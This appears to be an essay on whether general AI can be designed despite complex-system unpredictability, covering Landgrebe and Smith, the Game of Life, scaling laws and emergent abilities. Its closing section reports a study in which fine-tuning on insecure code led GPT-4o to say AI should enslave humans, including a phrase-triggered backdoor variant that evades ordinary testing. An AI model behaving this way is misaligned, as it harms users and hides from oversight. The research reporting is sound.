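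In the second argument Simon reconstructs, people cope with a world full of complex systems, but a computer could do so only by modelling those systems adequately. He replies that people don't cope very well. They can't predict the weather a month ahead, for example, so they pack both sun cream and an umbrella. If coping means mastery, people can't do it either, and if it means muddling through, a computer may be able to do that with rough models. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument was flawed but said it was Simon's, not theirs. In 2021, though, they had written that any artificial agent would have to cope with surroundings that complex systems produce, and that designing such an agent requires mathematical models.

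*Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023) also argues that digital systems can have the features on the book's list. While a network is training, for example, its parameters change, and it can get stuck in one region of possible settings and never visit the others, which makes the process non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith replied to similar examples that a program can produce output like a complex system's without being one. That is true by their definitions, but premise 1 is about intelligence, so they would still have to show that a system cannot be intelligent without being complex in their sense.

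### The paper of October 2026

In their latest paper, Landgrebe and Smith answer two other groups of critics, those who rely on theorems and those who rely on test scores, and make several concessions. They now call language models partial models of a complex system, and accept that these capture mostly correct syntax. They describe such models as very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. They also accept that models still achieve measurable, though more modest, results on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data, and that flaws in the tests don't prove their own thesis.

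The first theorem says that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy over a bounded range of inputs. The authors reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, that real environments don't stay within fixed bounds, and that there may be no stable function to approximate. They are right that the theorem does not establish AGI, though they also accept that it shows the capacity to represent functions is not the bottleneck.

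The other theoretical argument comes from physics. In 1985, David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. The authors reasonably object that this principle is a conjecture, and that using it would mean specifying the state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. They add that even an exact simulation of a brain would not be a model that predicts its surroundings. But a living brain isn't such a model either, and an exact simulation would cope as well as the brain it copied.

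Their reply to Deutsch's principle also changes their claim. In 2022 they said that AGI was impossible "for a priori reasons of mathematics". They now say they never claimed that a complex system's dynamics would be uncomputable once known, only that nobody can obtain the necessary equations and measurements. They call this "in-practice unobtainability". It is close to the weaker of Rapaport's two readings, but they still conclude that no machine will ever achieve AGI.

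As evidence against test scores, they cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best models had scored nearly 80 per cent. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Leading models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that scores were too high. But some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which would make scores too low. They also report that leading models scored only about 23 per cent on a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, when it was released, though they acknowledge that its problems are longer and harder.

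### Predictions about conversation

The most specific predictions are older and come from *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), in which Landgrebe and Smith argued that AGI requires the ability to hold a conversation on any subject, and that no machine would have it. They described chatbots whose answers were bland and repetitive and became less coherent as a conversation went on. They wrote that either flaw would make anyone realise immediately that they were not talking to a person. GPT-2, an early language model, had answered only 4.1 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, they noted, and they did not expect far more data to solve the problem.

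The prediction that people would notice has failed, at least for short conversations. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. The judges chose GPT-4.5, which had been told to adopt a human persona, 73 per cent of the time. Five minutes is too short to test the claim about growing incoherence. Today's models can take in hundreds of pages of earlier conversation, though they still lose track of details.

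Landgrebe and Smith also wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from scores for its actions, could not produce convincing conversation, because nothing in a conversation could be scored automatically and consistently. By 2022 developers had found a workable scoring method. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the score. Landgrebe and Smith now object that rankings based on people's preferences reward persuasiveness, which is a fair criticism of the score but a different claim from their earlier one that there could be no score.

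Some of their other claims are hard to test. In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that a model trained on recorded conversations would fail soon, if not in the next conversation. A thousand good conversations don't refute that, because a model that fails once in 10,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 without failing. People have bad conversations too, but Landgrebe and Smith say a machine's failure will be of a kind that shows it cannot meet basic human expectations. Without a rule for recognising that kind of failure in advance, any mistake could count as confirmation. Their claim that machines have no intentions is even harder to test, because they don't accept human-like output as evidence of intentions.

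In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith made a new prediction, that machines will prove unable to cope with sequences of words or symbols absent from their training data if testers keep renewing their material and keep it out of training. Taken literally, this is already false. A model that uses 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of twenty, so almost any long sentence a user types is new to it, and models routinely answer such sentences. The proofs of long-open mathematical problems that AI systems found in 2026 weren't in the training data either. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean situations that are new in some deeper way, but they would have to say which ones before machines are tested on them.

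They also say they are confident that nobody can design a test for reliable performance in a changing world that developers won't learn to optimise for. This is hard to reconcile with their prediction, because the prediction relies on tests that resist optimisation. Any such test that can detect a machine's failure can also detect its success.

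## Does unpredictable behaviour rule out design?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that engineers need a model of a system before they can build it. Loosemore held a milder version of this view and illustrated it with the Game of Life, so we can compare his view with what people have since done in the game.

The forward problem is to predict what a known set of rules will produce, and the inverse problem is to find rules that produce a chosen result. Li, Ren and Lu (2026) define both formally in *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*. They warn that the inverse problem may have no solution or several, and that a small change in the target can change the solution abruptly.

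In October 2007 Loosemore argued that difficulty with the forward problem carries over to the inverse one. Newton could get from the shape of the planets' orbits to a law of gravity because a short derivation connects the two. If the orbits had instead had a bizarre shape that came from exchanges among five million kinds of particle, and that only a simulation could reveal, Newton would in his view never have found a hypothesis to test. Conway would have been in the same position if he had looked for a rule to produce particular patterns.

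Loosemore's claim that no function leads from Life's rule to a list of its regular forms is too strong if taken literally. An oscillator is a pattern that returns to its original state after a fixed number of steps, called its period. A program can go through all finite patterns in order of size, run each one for 30 steps and print those that have returned to their original state. Given enough time, it will print every oscillator of period 30. But it finds them by running every candidate, which Loosemore refused to count as an explanation, and it can never report that there are no more to find.

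How hard it is to predict a system's behaviour doesn't determine how hard it is to design a system with a chosen behaviour, though. *Conway's Gradient of Life* (2020) shows a grid of 239 by 200 cells that turns into a rough portrait of Conway after a single step. Calculating that step is trivial. The inverse problem, finding a grid that produces a chosen picture exactly, is much harder because it means searching among 2⁴⁷⁸⁰⁰ grids, so the portrait is only approximate. In other cases the inverse problem can be easier than prediction, because a designer needs only one solution whose behaviour they can establish and can ignore systems they don't understand.

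### Machines made of gliders

Most people who design things in Life keep Conway's rule and look for a starting pattern that does what they want. This is also an inverse problem, but not the one Loosemore asked about. Wolfram (2025) tells the history of these designs in *What Can We Learn about Engineering and Innovation from Half a Century*.

The first glider gun dates from November 1970. People running the R pentomino had noticed a shape at step 785 and named it the queen bee. It behaves in an orderly way for a while and then breaks up. They found that two blocks, which are squares of four live cells that never change, can make it shuttle back and forth forever. Two queen bees shuttling towards each other collide every 30 steps, and each collision throws off a glider. They saw something useful in a simulation and found a way to stabilise it, without deriving any of this from the rule.

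People can build logic gates with glider guns. A glider that arrives at an agreed time stands for 1, and a gap stands for 0. Two gliders that meet at the right angle and moment destroy each other.

- For NOT A, aim a gun's steady stream across signal A. Where A has a glider, the two destroy each other and leave a gap. Where A has a gap, the gun's glider gets through.
- For A AND B, aim the NOT A stream across signal B. A glider in B survives only where NOT A has a gap, which is where A has a glider.

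Builders can make every other logical operation from these two. Conway published his proof that Life contains a universal computer in 1982, and according to LifeWiki's *Universal computer* this had been his aim from the start. That proof and others like it used machines that need complicated encoding of their input and output. In 2000 Paul Rendell directly built a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table. *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* presents his later extension of it to a universal version, which can carry out any computation. The universal machine's tape consists of two stacks that keep growing, because the machine builds new sections from colliding gliders. *Building a computer in Conway's game of life* describes a machine that is closer to an ordinary computer and easier to program. It carries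 information in beams of gliders, with enough space between gliders for the beams to cross.

Boschetti and Gray suggest in *A Turing test for emergence* that the only way to act on gliders is to rewrite the rule. These machines are counterexamples, because their builders stop, copy and redirect gliders by placing other patterns in their path, without changing the rule.

### Tested parts and searches

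A live cell affects only itself and the eight cells around it, so no influence travels faster than one cell per step. If 1,000 empty cells separate two machines, neither can disturb the other for about 500 steps, whatever they do. Builders use this limit to keep parts separate, and let them interact only through gliders aimed at chosen places. Most of the parts they use are old and thoroughly tested. The most common is the eater, although it seldom arises from random starting patterns.

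Timing makes this harder. A glider reflector from 1971 is an oscillator with a period of 15, and works only if the glider arrives at the right point in the oscillator's cycle. It happens to fit the original gun because the gun's period, 30, is a multiple of 15. In 2013 enthusiasts completed the "snark", a reflector that stays still until a glider hits it and works whenever the glider arrives. Such a part puts fewer constraints on the parts around it, much like a program with a simple entry condition in a compositional proof.

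Careful construction can make a pattern's fate predictable even when nobody could run it to the end. Wolfram describes attempts to find patterns that live as long as possible and then die out. Among nearly 10¹⁶ random patterns of 16 by 16 cells, the longest-lived one that died lasted 1,413 steps. In 2022 someone designed a pattern within a 32-by-32 square that lasts 30,274 steps. A pattern of 116 by 86 cells followed a year later. There is a proof that it eventually dies, but it lasts at least 17↑↑↑3 steps, more than any computer could run. That number is a tower of powers of 17 whose height is itself a tower of seventeen 17s.

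Still, Loosemore could point out that a large share of the work in Life is search. Wolfram analysed the descriptions of recently recorded structures and found that search had become the main way of finding new ones, though he gives no exact percentage. Programs try up to a trillion random starting patterns and keep whatever is useful. Oscillators show where design and search each work best. In 1996 people realised they could make an oscillator of any sufficiently large period by sending a signal round a loop of the right length. Short periods leave no room for such a loop, and nobody had an oscillator of period 19 until 2023.

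Construction and search also produce different kinds of patterns. Constructed patterns have separate parts that a person can follow, but they can be enormous. The first spaceship (a moving pattern, like the glider) to travel 31 cells every 240 steps took up a rectangle of 934,852 by 290,482 cells. Patterns found by search are often tiny and may have no separable parts. Wolfram observes that oscillators of a given period have generally become less modular as people have found smaller ones.

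Builders often combine the methods. In 2017 a search found a pattern that almost moved like a chess knight, two cells down and one across, but fell apart after six steps. The next year another search found a tail that fixed it. Loosemore thought this strategy of building something that nearly works and then looking for the missing piece would almost certainly fail in AI. Builders also find ways to contain unpredictable patterns. When two R pentominoes are surrounded by four eaters, they behave in what looks like a random way, but the eaters contain them and the whole arrangement repeats every 129 steps.

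Fromm, in *On Engineering and Emergence*, recommends much the same approach for artificial systems generally. He finds no formal method for getting from a desired global behaviour to local rules. Instead, he suggests treating each system as a small universe, finding its equivalents of gliders and blinkers by experiment, and then combining them. In Life, then, Loosemore was largely right about how people find parts, but those parts combine far more predictably than he led people to expect.

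A builder in Conway's Game of Life controls the whole grid, where one stray glider can wreck a machine. AI designers may not have that control. Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022), in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, point out that engineers normally rely on keeping a component's inputs separate from its outputs. An AI system changes its surroundings, which then change what it receives, so a property established for a part on its own may not hold once the system is in use. They would still apply the usual engineering methods to the stable core of a neural network, such as the way it passes signals between layers, but they don't think those methods work for its weights and training data.

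### Asking coarser questions

Designers rarely need to know what every part of a system will do, and a less detailed question may be easier to answer. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, using the 256 elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule sets the next colour for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

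They divided the row into blocks of N cells and chose a way, P, of turning each block into a single coarse cell. Then they looked for a rule g for the coarse cells that satisfies

P(fᴺ(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = g(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃))

for all possible blocks x₁, x₂ and x₃. Here fᴺ gives the middle block after N steps of the original rule. If the equation holds, running the original for N steps and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and running g once. The match has to be exact.

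Under rule 146, for example, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if exactly one neighbour is black and the other two cells are white. The result looks random. We can group the cells into blocks of three and call a block black only if all three of its cells are black. Checking the cases shows that three black cells in a row can arise only from five in a row one step earlier, and therefore only from nine in a row three steps earlier. So a block is black exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black three steps earlier. This is rule 128, which is very simple. It follows that a solid black stretch of 301 cells loses one cell at each end per step, leaving a single cell after 150 steps, however disordered the surrounding cells are.

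Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. They failed with rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals, 16 in all, and suspected that they just lacked computing power. There are 2 to the power 2ᴺ ways to map blocks of N cells to single black or white cells, so they could try them all only up to N = 4. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a search that abandons hopeless mappings early and reached N = 7, where there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them. They found 56 new coarse-grainings between elementary rules, all with blocks of five or six cells. They saw no pattern in which mappings work, so finding a good coarse description may take a lot of brute-force search.

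The figure of 240 is less impressive for irreducible systems. In their earlier letter, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote that rule 110 was the only elementary rule that anyone had proved irreducible. They did simplify it, but they acknowledge that the result is trivial. Rule 110 never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white, so if a coarse cell is black only for that sequence, every coarse cell is white after one step. Rule 146 has a much more useful coarse description, but nobody had proved the rule irreducible.

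To show that a useful case is possible in principle, they combined rule 110 with rule 128 in a system where each cell follows both rules independently. The combined system is irreducible, though its rule 128 half is easy to predict. So irreducibility in the details doesn't prevent exact prediction of some other feature of the system. But the designer can't simply choose which coarse questions have easy answers.

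### Training a rule to produce a pattern

Loosemore asked how to find the rule, and remarked that no engineer had tried to work back to one from the patterns they wanted. But others had proposed and tried this before he wrote. According to Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of 'Game of Life'* (2025), Wolfram suggested "complexity engineering" in 1986. In the 1990s Melanie Mitchell, James Crutchfield and Peter Hraber used a genetic algorithm to look for rules that would bring every cell to the initial majority state, with each cell responding only to its neighbours. The algorithm found rules under which live and dead regions grow or shrink until one fills the whole row. In 1995 Mark Land and Richard Belew proved that no two-state rule of this kind is right in every case, so this inverse problem has good approximate solutions but no perfect one.

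*Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020) introduced a more powerful method, which replaces the table of rules with a small neural network. Every cell uses the same network, which takes in the state of the cell and its neighbours and outputs the cell's next state. Training starts with a single live cell and runs the network for many steps, then uses backpropagation to adjust the weights so that the result comes closer to a target picture, such as a lizard. This only works if small changes have small effects, so the cells take values anywhere between 0 and 1. The cells also need extra values that don't appear in the picture but help to guide its growth.

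The network has about 8,000 parameters, whereas a direct translation of the Game of Life's rule needs only 25. Much of the extra size is there to make learning easier. Some of the trained patterns also repaired themselves after damage without being trained to. When Mordvintsev did train for repair, one pattern protected its eyes by growing a third. This was possible because the training rewarded an outcome without specifying how the cells should achieve it.

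In the Google project *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) went back to cells made only of zeros and ones. Their rule is a circuit of logic gates with fixed wiring, and training determines which of the 16 possible two-input operations each gate performs. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of all 16, with AND written as ab and OR as a + b − ab. If a gate is 60 per cent AND and 40 per cent OR, inputs of 1 and 0 give an output of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If an output of 1 would be better, training shifts weight towards OR. After training, each gate keeps only its most heavily weighted operation.

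They first trained the system on all 512 arrangements of a cell and its neighbours in Life, and it learned the rule perfectly. The examples already contained the answer, so this wasn't an inverse problem in Loosemore's sense. The next task was an inverse problem, because they specified only that random 16-by-16 grids should become a checkerboard after 20 steps, and measured the error only at the end. Training found a circuit that they could reduce to five gates. It also worked on a larger grid when they ran it for longer, and it restored the pattern after they switched some of the cells off and back on. The circuit for producing a lizard pattern on a 20-by-20 grid used 577 active gates, with 128 bits of memory in each cell.

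So people can now start with a pattern and get a local rule for it without deriving the rule or trying every possibility. Loosemore's doubt about Conway no longer holds for pictures like these. However, a picture is an unusually helpful target because every correctly coloured cell counts as partial success. The corresponding target for general intelligence is much harder to specify. Miotti and colleagues also report that training was numerically unstable and needed a lot of tuning, and that larger tasks remain difficult.

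### Rice's theorem

Some people think mathematics rules out this kind of design. Their argument depends on a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 about properties of what a program does, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it prints the number 1. For any program M, we could write a new program that runs M without printing anything and then prints 1. The new program prints 1 exactly if M halts, so we could use the checker to determine whether M halts. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every M, so the checker can't exist. Similar reasoning applies to every other property of this kind.

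The theorem applies to a checker that must give a correct answer for every program. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" is possible, and a designer can reject every program that gets this answer. Designers can also write programs so that the question is easy to answer. For example, if a language requires programmers to state in advance how many times each loop will repeat, every program in it halts, although some useful programs can't be written in that language. Or designers can build in a single property that holds whatever the rest of the program computes, like the fixed total of the three bank accounts.

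A reader of Demski's blog put this more bluntly in 2008, writing that programmers have known about Turing's result for decades and still write programs that work.

### Demski's two kinds of irreducibility

In the post that prompted this comment, Demski separated two ideas that Loosemore had run together. One comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who studied facts that are true "for no reason", in the sense that no proof from simpler principles exists. His best-known example is the probability that a program made of random bits will halt,

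Ω = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over all programs p that halt, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. Anyone who knew the first 1,000 binary digits of Ω could work out which programs of up to 1,000 bits halt. But any consistent set of axioms can establish only a limited number of the digits.

The other idea is Wolfram's computational irreducibility, where one can always get the answer by running the system. Demski thought this kind mattered more for AI and was easier to accept. A program planning 20 errands must find the best of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. If people could predict its answer from the basic rules, they wouldn't need the program. So a designer who tries to solve such problems exactly will encounter irreducibility, but Demski did not see why this should count against designing AI by logic.

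A real machine can't examine all the orders, though, so it has to dismiss some without being sure that they are bad. Such approximations usually don't follow from the description of a problem, as exact methods often do, so Demski allowed for experiment.

Loosemore replied that his case was empirical and rested on the mechanisms that known complex systems share, not on the limits of mathematics. If so, his argument doesn't depend on theorems like Rice's, and showing that designers can get round them doesn't refute it. Better evidence against it would be a system that has such mechanisms but was built to a specification. Trained cellular automata only partly qualify. They have two of the four features he listed in 2008, memory and nonlinearity, but they lack development, because their rule stays fixed after training, and identity, because every cell follows the same rule.

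## Can the behaviour of a trained network be predicted from its training?

Large language models are a better test of Loosemore's argument than trained cellular automata, because a language model in training arguably has all four features on his 2008 list. Its weights retain traces of earlier examples, its units change roles as it learns, each unit has its own connections, and the units respond nonlinearly. How much developers can predict about a model depends on whether they are predicting its average error, its score on a particular test, or its behaviour in a situation they didn't anticipate.

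### The formula for average error

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it assigns probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is 0.69 when p is one half and 2.30 when p is one tenth.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's average loss falls as a power law in model size and the amounts of data and computation. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's depth and width hardly mattered within a wide range. In a power law, each doubling of one quantity multiplies the other by the same factor. Researchers can therefore train a series of small models and extrapolate the trend to predict the loss of a large one.

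Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which isn't zero because nobody can be sure of the next word. The second term is the cost of having too few weights, and the third is the cost of too little training. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

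Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. The formula gives these figures for two DeepMind models that cost about the same to train:

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited training | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

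Most of Gopher's avoidable error came from training on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla on more text, and it predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large and varied collection.

Kaplan's earlier exponents imply that a developer with ten times as much computation should train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much data, whereas Hoffmann's imply increasing both about 3.2 times. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier mistake to extrapolating from runs that had not finished learning. By the time Hoffmann's group corrected it, several developers had built models far too large for their data. Hoffmann's rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per weight, gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computation, but a developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained for much longer,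 because it is cheaper to run.

### How well the formula holds

The formula's constants were less certain than Hoffmann's team reported. Using the formula, the team gave a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets the best model size. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues partly reconstructed the team's data and calculated that a range this narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500. The new fit still supported the team's advice to increase model size and training data together.

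*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on two large grids of models. Inside the range used for fitting, its predictions were off by about 0.8 per cent on average. For models well beyond that range in both size and data, they were off by 2.5 per cent on one grid and 5.2 per cent on the other. An error of 5 per cent on a loss near 2 is 0.1, nearly twice the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

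Part of the trouble is the plus sign between the two costs, which implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. The measurements show that growing both together helps more than that. Videau and colleagues therefore raise the sum of the two costs to a fitted power k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

This cut the error from 5.2 per cent to 0.7 on one grid, but only from 2.5 per cent to 2.3 on the other. At the scale of the largest models, the two formulas give optimal ratios of data to weights that differ by a factor of 100. A formula can therefore predict the loss closely and still be a poor guide to design.

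The smooth curve also describes only the best networks of a given size that a thorough search of training settings can find. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, looked for scaling laws in models with as few as 4 million weights, varying settings such as the size of each training step. They found no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size. The law was clearly visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings, which is why earlier researchers could miss the need for a thorough search.

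### Can anyone derive the curve?

Kaplan and Hoffmann measured these regularities but did not derive them from the rule that updates each weight. Theory has since partly explained them. The formula that predicts the benefit of more text from two statistics of the language comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They say that no earlier theory could predict the exponent for any modern language model trained on real text. They estimated one of the two statistics with trained language models, because there are far too many possible contexts to count directly. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from the fact that a few words are very common and most are rare, and reaches a power law through a chain of assumptions. It leaves the values of the exponents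 to a fuller theory.

Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, begin with the update rule but apply it to something much simpler than a language model. They treat the loss as a bowl with infinitely many independent directions, and a model with N weights can move along the first N of them. Direction n starts with an excess loss of P/n^p, and each step of gradient descent multiplies that excess by (1 − c/n^q)², where c is a constant. The first directions are steep, so the model learns them quickly, while later ones are shallow and slow. After K steps the excess loss is

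Σ_{n≤N} (P/n^p)(1 − c/n^q)^(2K) + Σ_{n>N} P/n^p

plus a term for the randomness of the examples. The first sum is tiny for directions up to about n = (cK)^(1/q), which the model has already learned. If N is very large, the rest add up to something proportional to K^(−(p−1)/q). In this way a great many exponential decays, all at different speeds, combine into a power law.

This explains how a local rule can produce such a curve. But Li and Maddison still had to train small networks to find p, q and the other constants. With those constants, their model predicted losses better than Hoffmann's formula did for runs with up to 1,000 times as much computation.

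Loosemore's opponents can fairly claim scaling laws as a success. Loss is a global property of a network with hundreds of billions of interacting, adaptive parts, yet engineers can forecast it from the parameter count and the amount of training data, and use the forecast to plan. Loosemore could reply that people found these laws by building networks and watching them, as he recommended, and that fitting a curve to the results doesn't remove the disconnect between the parts and the global behaviour. He could add that nobody can work out from a predicted loss of 1.94 whether the model can translate Welsh.

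### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Chinchilla was predicted to give the right token a geometric mean probability of 14.4 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent for Gopher. But on a test of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. Skilled forecasters had predicted that the best score on the test would reach only 63.4 per cent by June 2023, and Chinchilla exceeded that more than a year earlier.

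In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities are emergent, meaning that small models lack them, large models have them, and nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

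Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring creates many of these jumps. If a task takes ten steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability s completes the task with probability s¹⁰. When s rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the success rate rises from about 11 per cent to 60 per cent. At s = 0.50 it is about 0.1 per cent, so the model would probably fail all 100 tasks in a 100-task test.

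The addition figures fit this quite well. Suppose that an answer has four digits and the model gets each digit right independently:

| Weights | Sums right | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

The score for whole sums rises by about 6 points per doubling in size between the first two models and by about 19 between the last two. Accuracy per digit rises by about 19 points per doubling and then 11, so the apparent acceleration disappears on this measure. Some of the apparent suddenness also came from having no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

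Schaeffer's group found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. They could also make abilities seem to emerge in image networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

However, the harsh score is often the one people care about. Someone who needs ten steps done correctly will find the second model useful and the first nearly useless. The reply still helps forecasters, who can measure accuracy on the steps in small models and calculate the harsh score from it. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described using a similar method to predict the model's success on a set of programming problems from models that had used at most a thousandth of the computation. But the same report describes a reasoning task on which bigger models had been getting steadily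 worse, until GPT-4 got almost every question right.

Changing how performance is scored doesn't remove every jump. In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small language models many times, changing only the random starting conditions. On some tasks the finished models fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that had not, with few in between. The chance of success rose gradually with model size, but even a modest rise, such as from 40 to 60 per cent, changes the typical run from a failure to a success. A developer could predict the success rate over 1,000 runs quite accurately but would be much less sure about a single run, and large models are usually trained only once.

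### From average error to test scores

Even when scores don't jump, a lower loss doesn't reliably bring a higher score on a particular test. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 (39 per cent) showed smooth, predictable improvement as the loss fell. Scores on the others got worse, went up and down, jumped, were very noisy or showed no trend.

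Small differences in method also mattered. On one set of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, although both studies trained models on the same text. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. In another comparison, the ranking of two training datasets reversed depending on which text the researchers used to measure the loss. Some of the irregularity may reflect poor measurement, as one trend seemed absent because the models being compared had losses that were too similar. The result therefore applies to the forecasting methods of the time, and better methods may make more tasks predictable.

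A network's abilities are more predictable when the training data stay the same. The 2026 work on small-scale experiments relies on a finding by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have roughly the same abilities, even if their size or design differs. For such models, the loss is a good coarse-grained description that summarises what matters about billions of weights, but researchers still have to find out by testing which abilities go with which loss.

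*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a second neural network to predict how a language model's scores will develop, instead of using a simple formula, which nobody has been able to derive. The second network receives the losses on individual tokens rather than their average. Over 66 tasks it outperformed the usual S-shaped curves by 44 per cent. This is useful to a developer, but the predictor is itself a network that nobody designed by hand.

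### What should count as emergence

Krakauer and colleagues think that both sides of the dispute over sudden jumps in ability are using the wrong definition of emergence. A program may do nothing useful until someone writes its last line, and nobody calls that sudden improvement emergent. They reserve the word for cases in which a system reorganises so that a simpler description predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics predicts a flow of water without tracking the molecules. A skill in a language model would count as emergent only if simplified internal variables explained it. Researchers can't establish this from test scores alone and have to look inside the network.

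They also distinguish two sources of order. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple and nearly identical parts produce a structure by interacting, as in a crystal. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes its structure from a rich environment, and learning or evolution adjusts its components one by one. Language models are of the second kind, which makes claims about them harder to assess. If training on enormous amounts of text has in effect programmed a skill into a network, the skill isn't emergent just because nobody wrote the program by hand.

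On this definition, emergence helps engineers because it gives them something simple to predict and control. Loosemore used the idea as a warning. The two views are compatible, and the glider fits both, but Krakauer's group asks whether a simple description exists, while Loosemore asks whether a designer could have known it before running the system.

The paper also denies that emergent capabilities amount to emergent intelligence, which it defines as solving many problems with few ideas and little effort. It compares language models to calculators, which have long been better than people at arithmetic. That comparison looks weaker now that AI systems have, in the past year, proved long-open mathematical conjectures, which requires finding ideas in a way that arithmetic on a calculator does not. Still, the paper's criterion is economy, and a system that learns from trillions of words is not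 economical by human standards.

### Training on insecure code

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect that few people would have thought to test for. They trained GPT-4o, already a polite and helpful assistant, further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

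The model sometimes generated statements that AI should enslave humans, dangerous advice for a bored user, or answers naming leading Nazis as ideal dinner guests. On eight selected questions, another model classified about 20 per cent of its answers as misaligned, meaning hostile to people or harmful, while the original GPT-4o produced none. On a wider set of questions, the misaligned model's rate was about 6 per cent. The researchers called this behaviour emergent misalignment. In the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, the rate reached about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1, a more capable model.

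In comparison runs, models trained on secure code stayed harmless, so further training on code was not enough to cause the misalignment. Another model was trained on code with the same flaws, but in its training examples the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. That model stayed harmless too. Someone who knew only what code the models had learned to write would have predicted the same behaviour from this model as from the misaligned one. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. Without the phrase, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed the problem.

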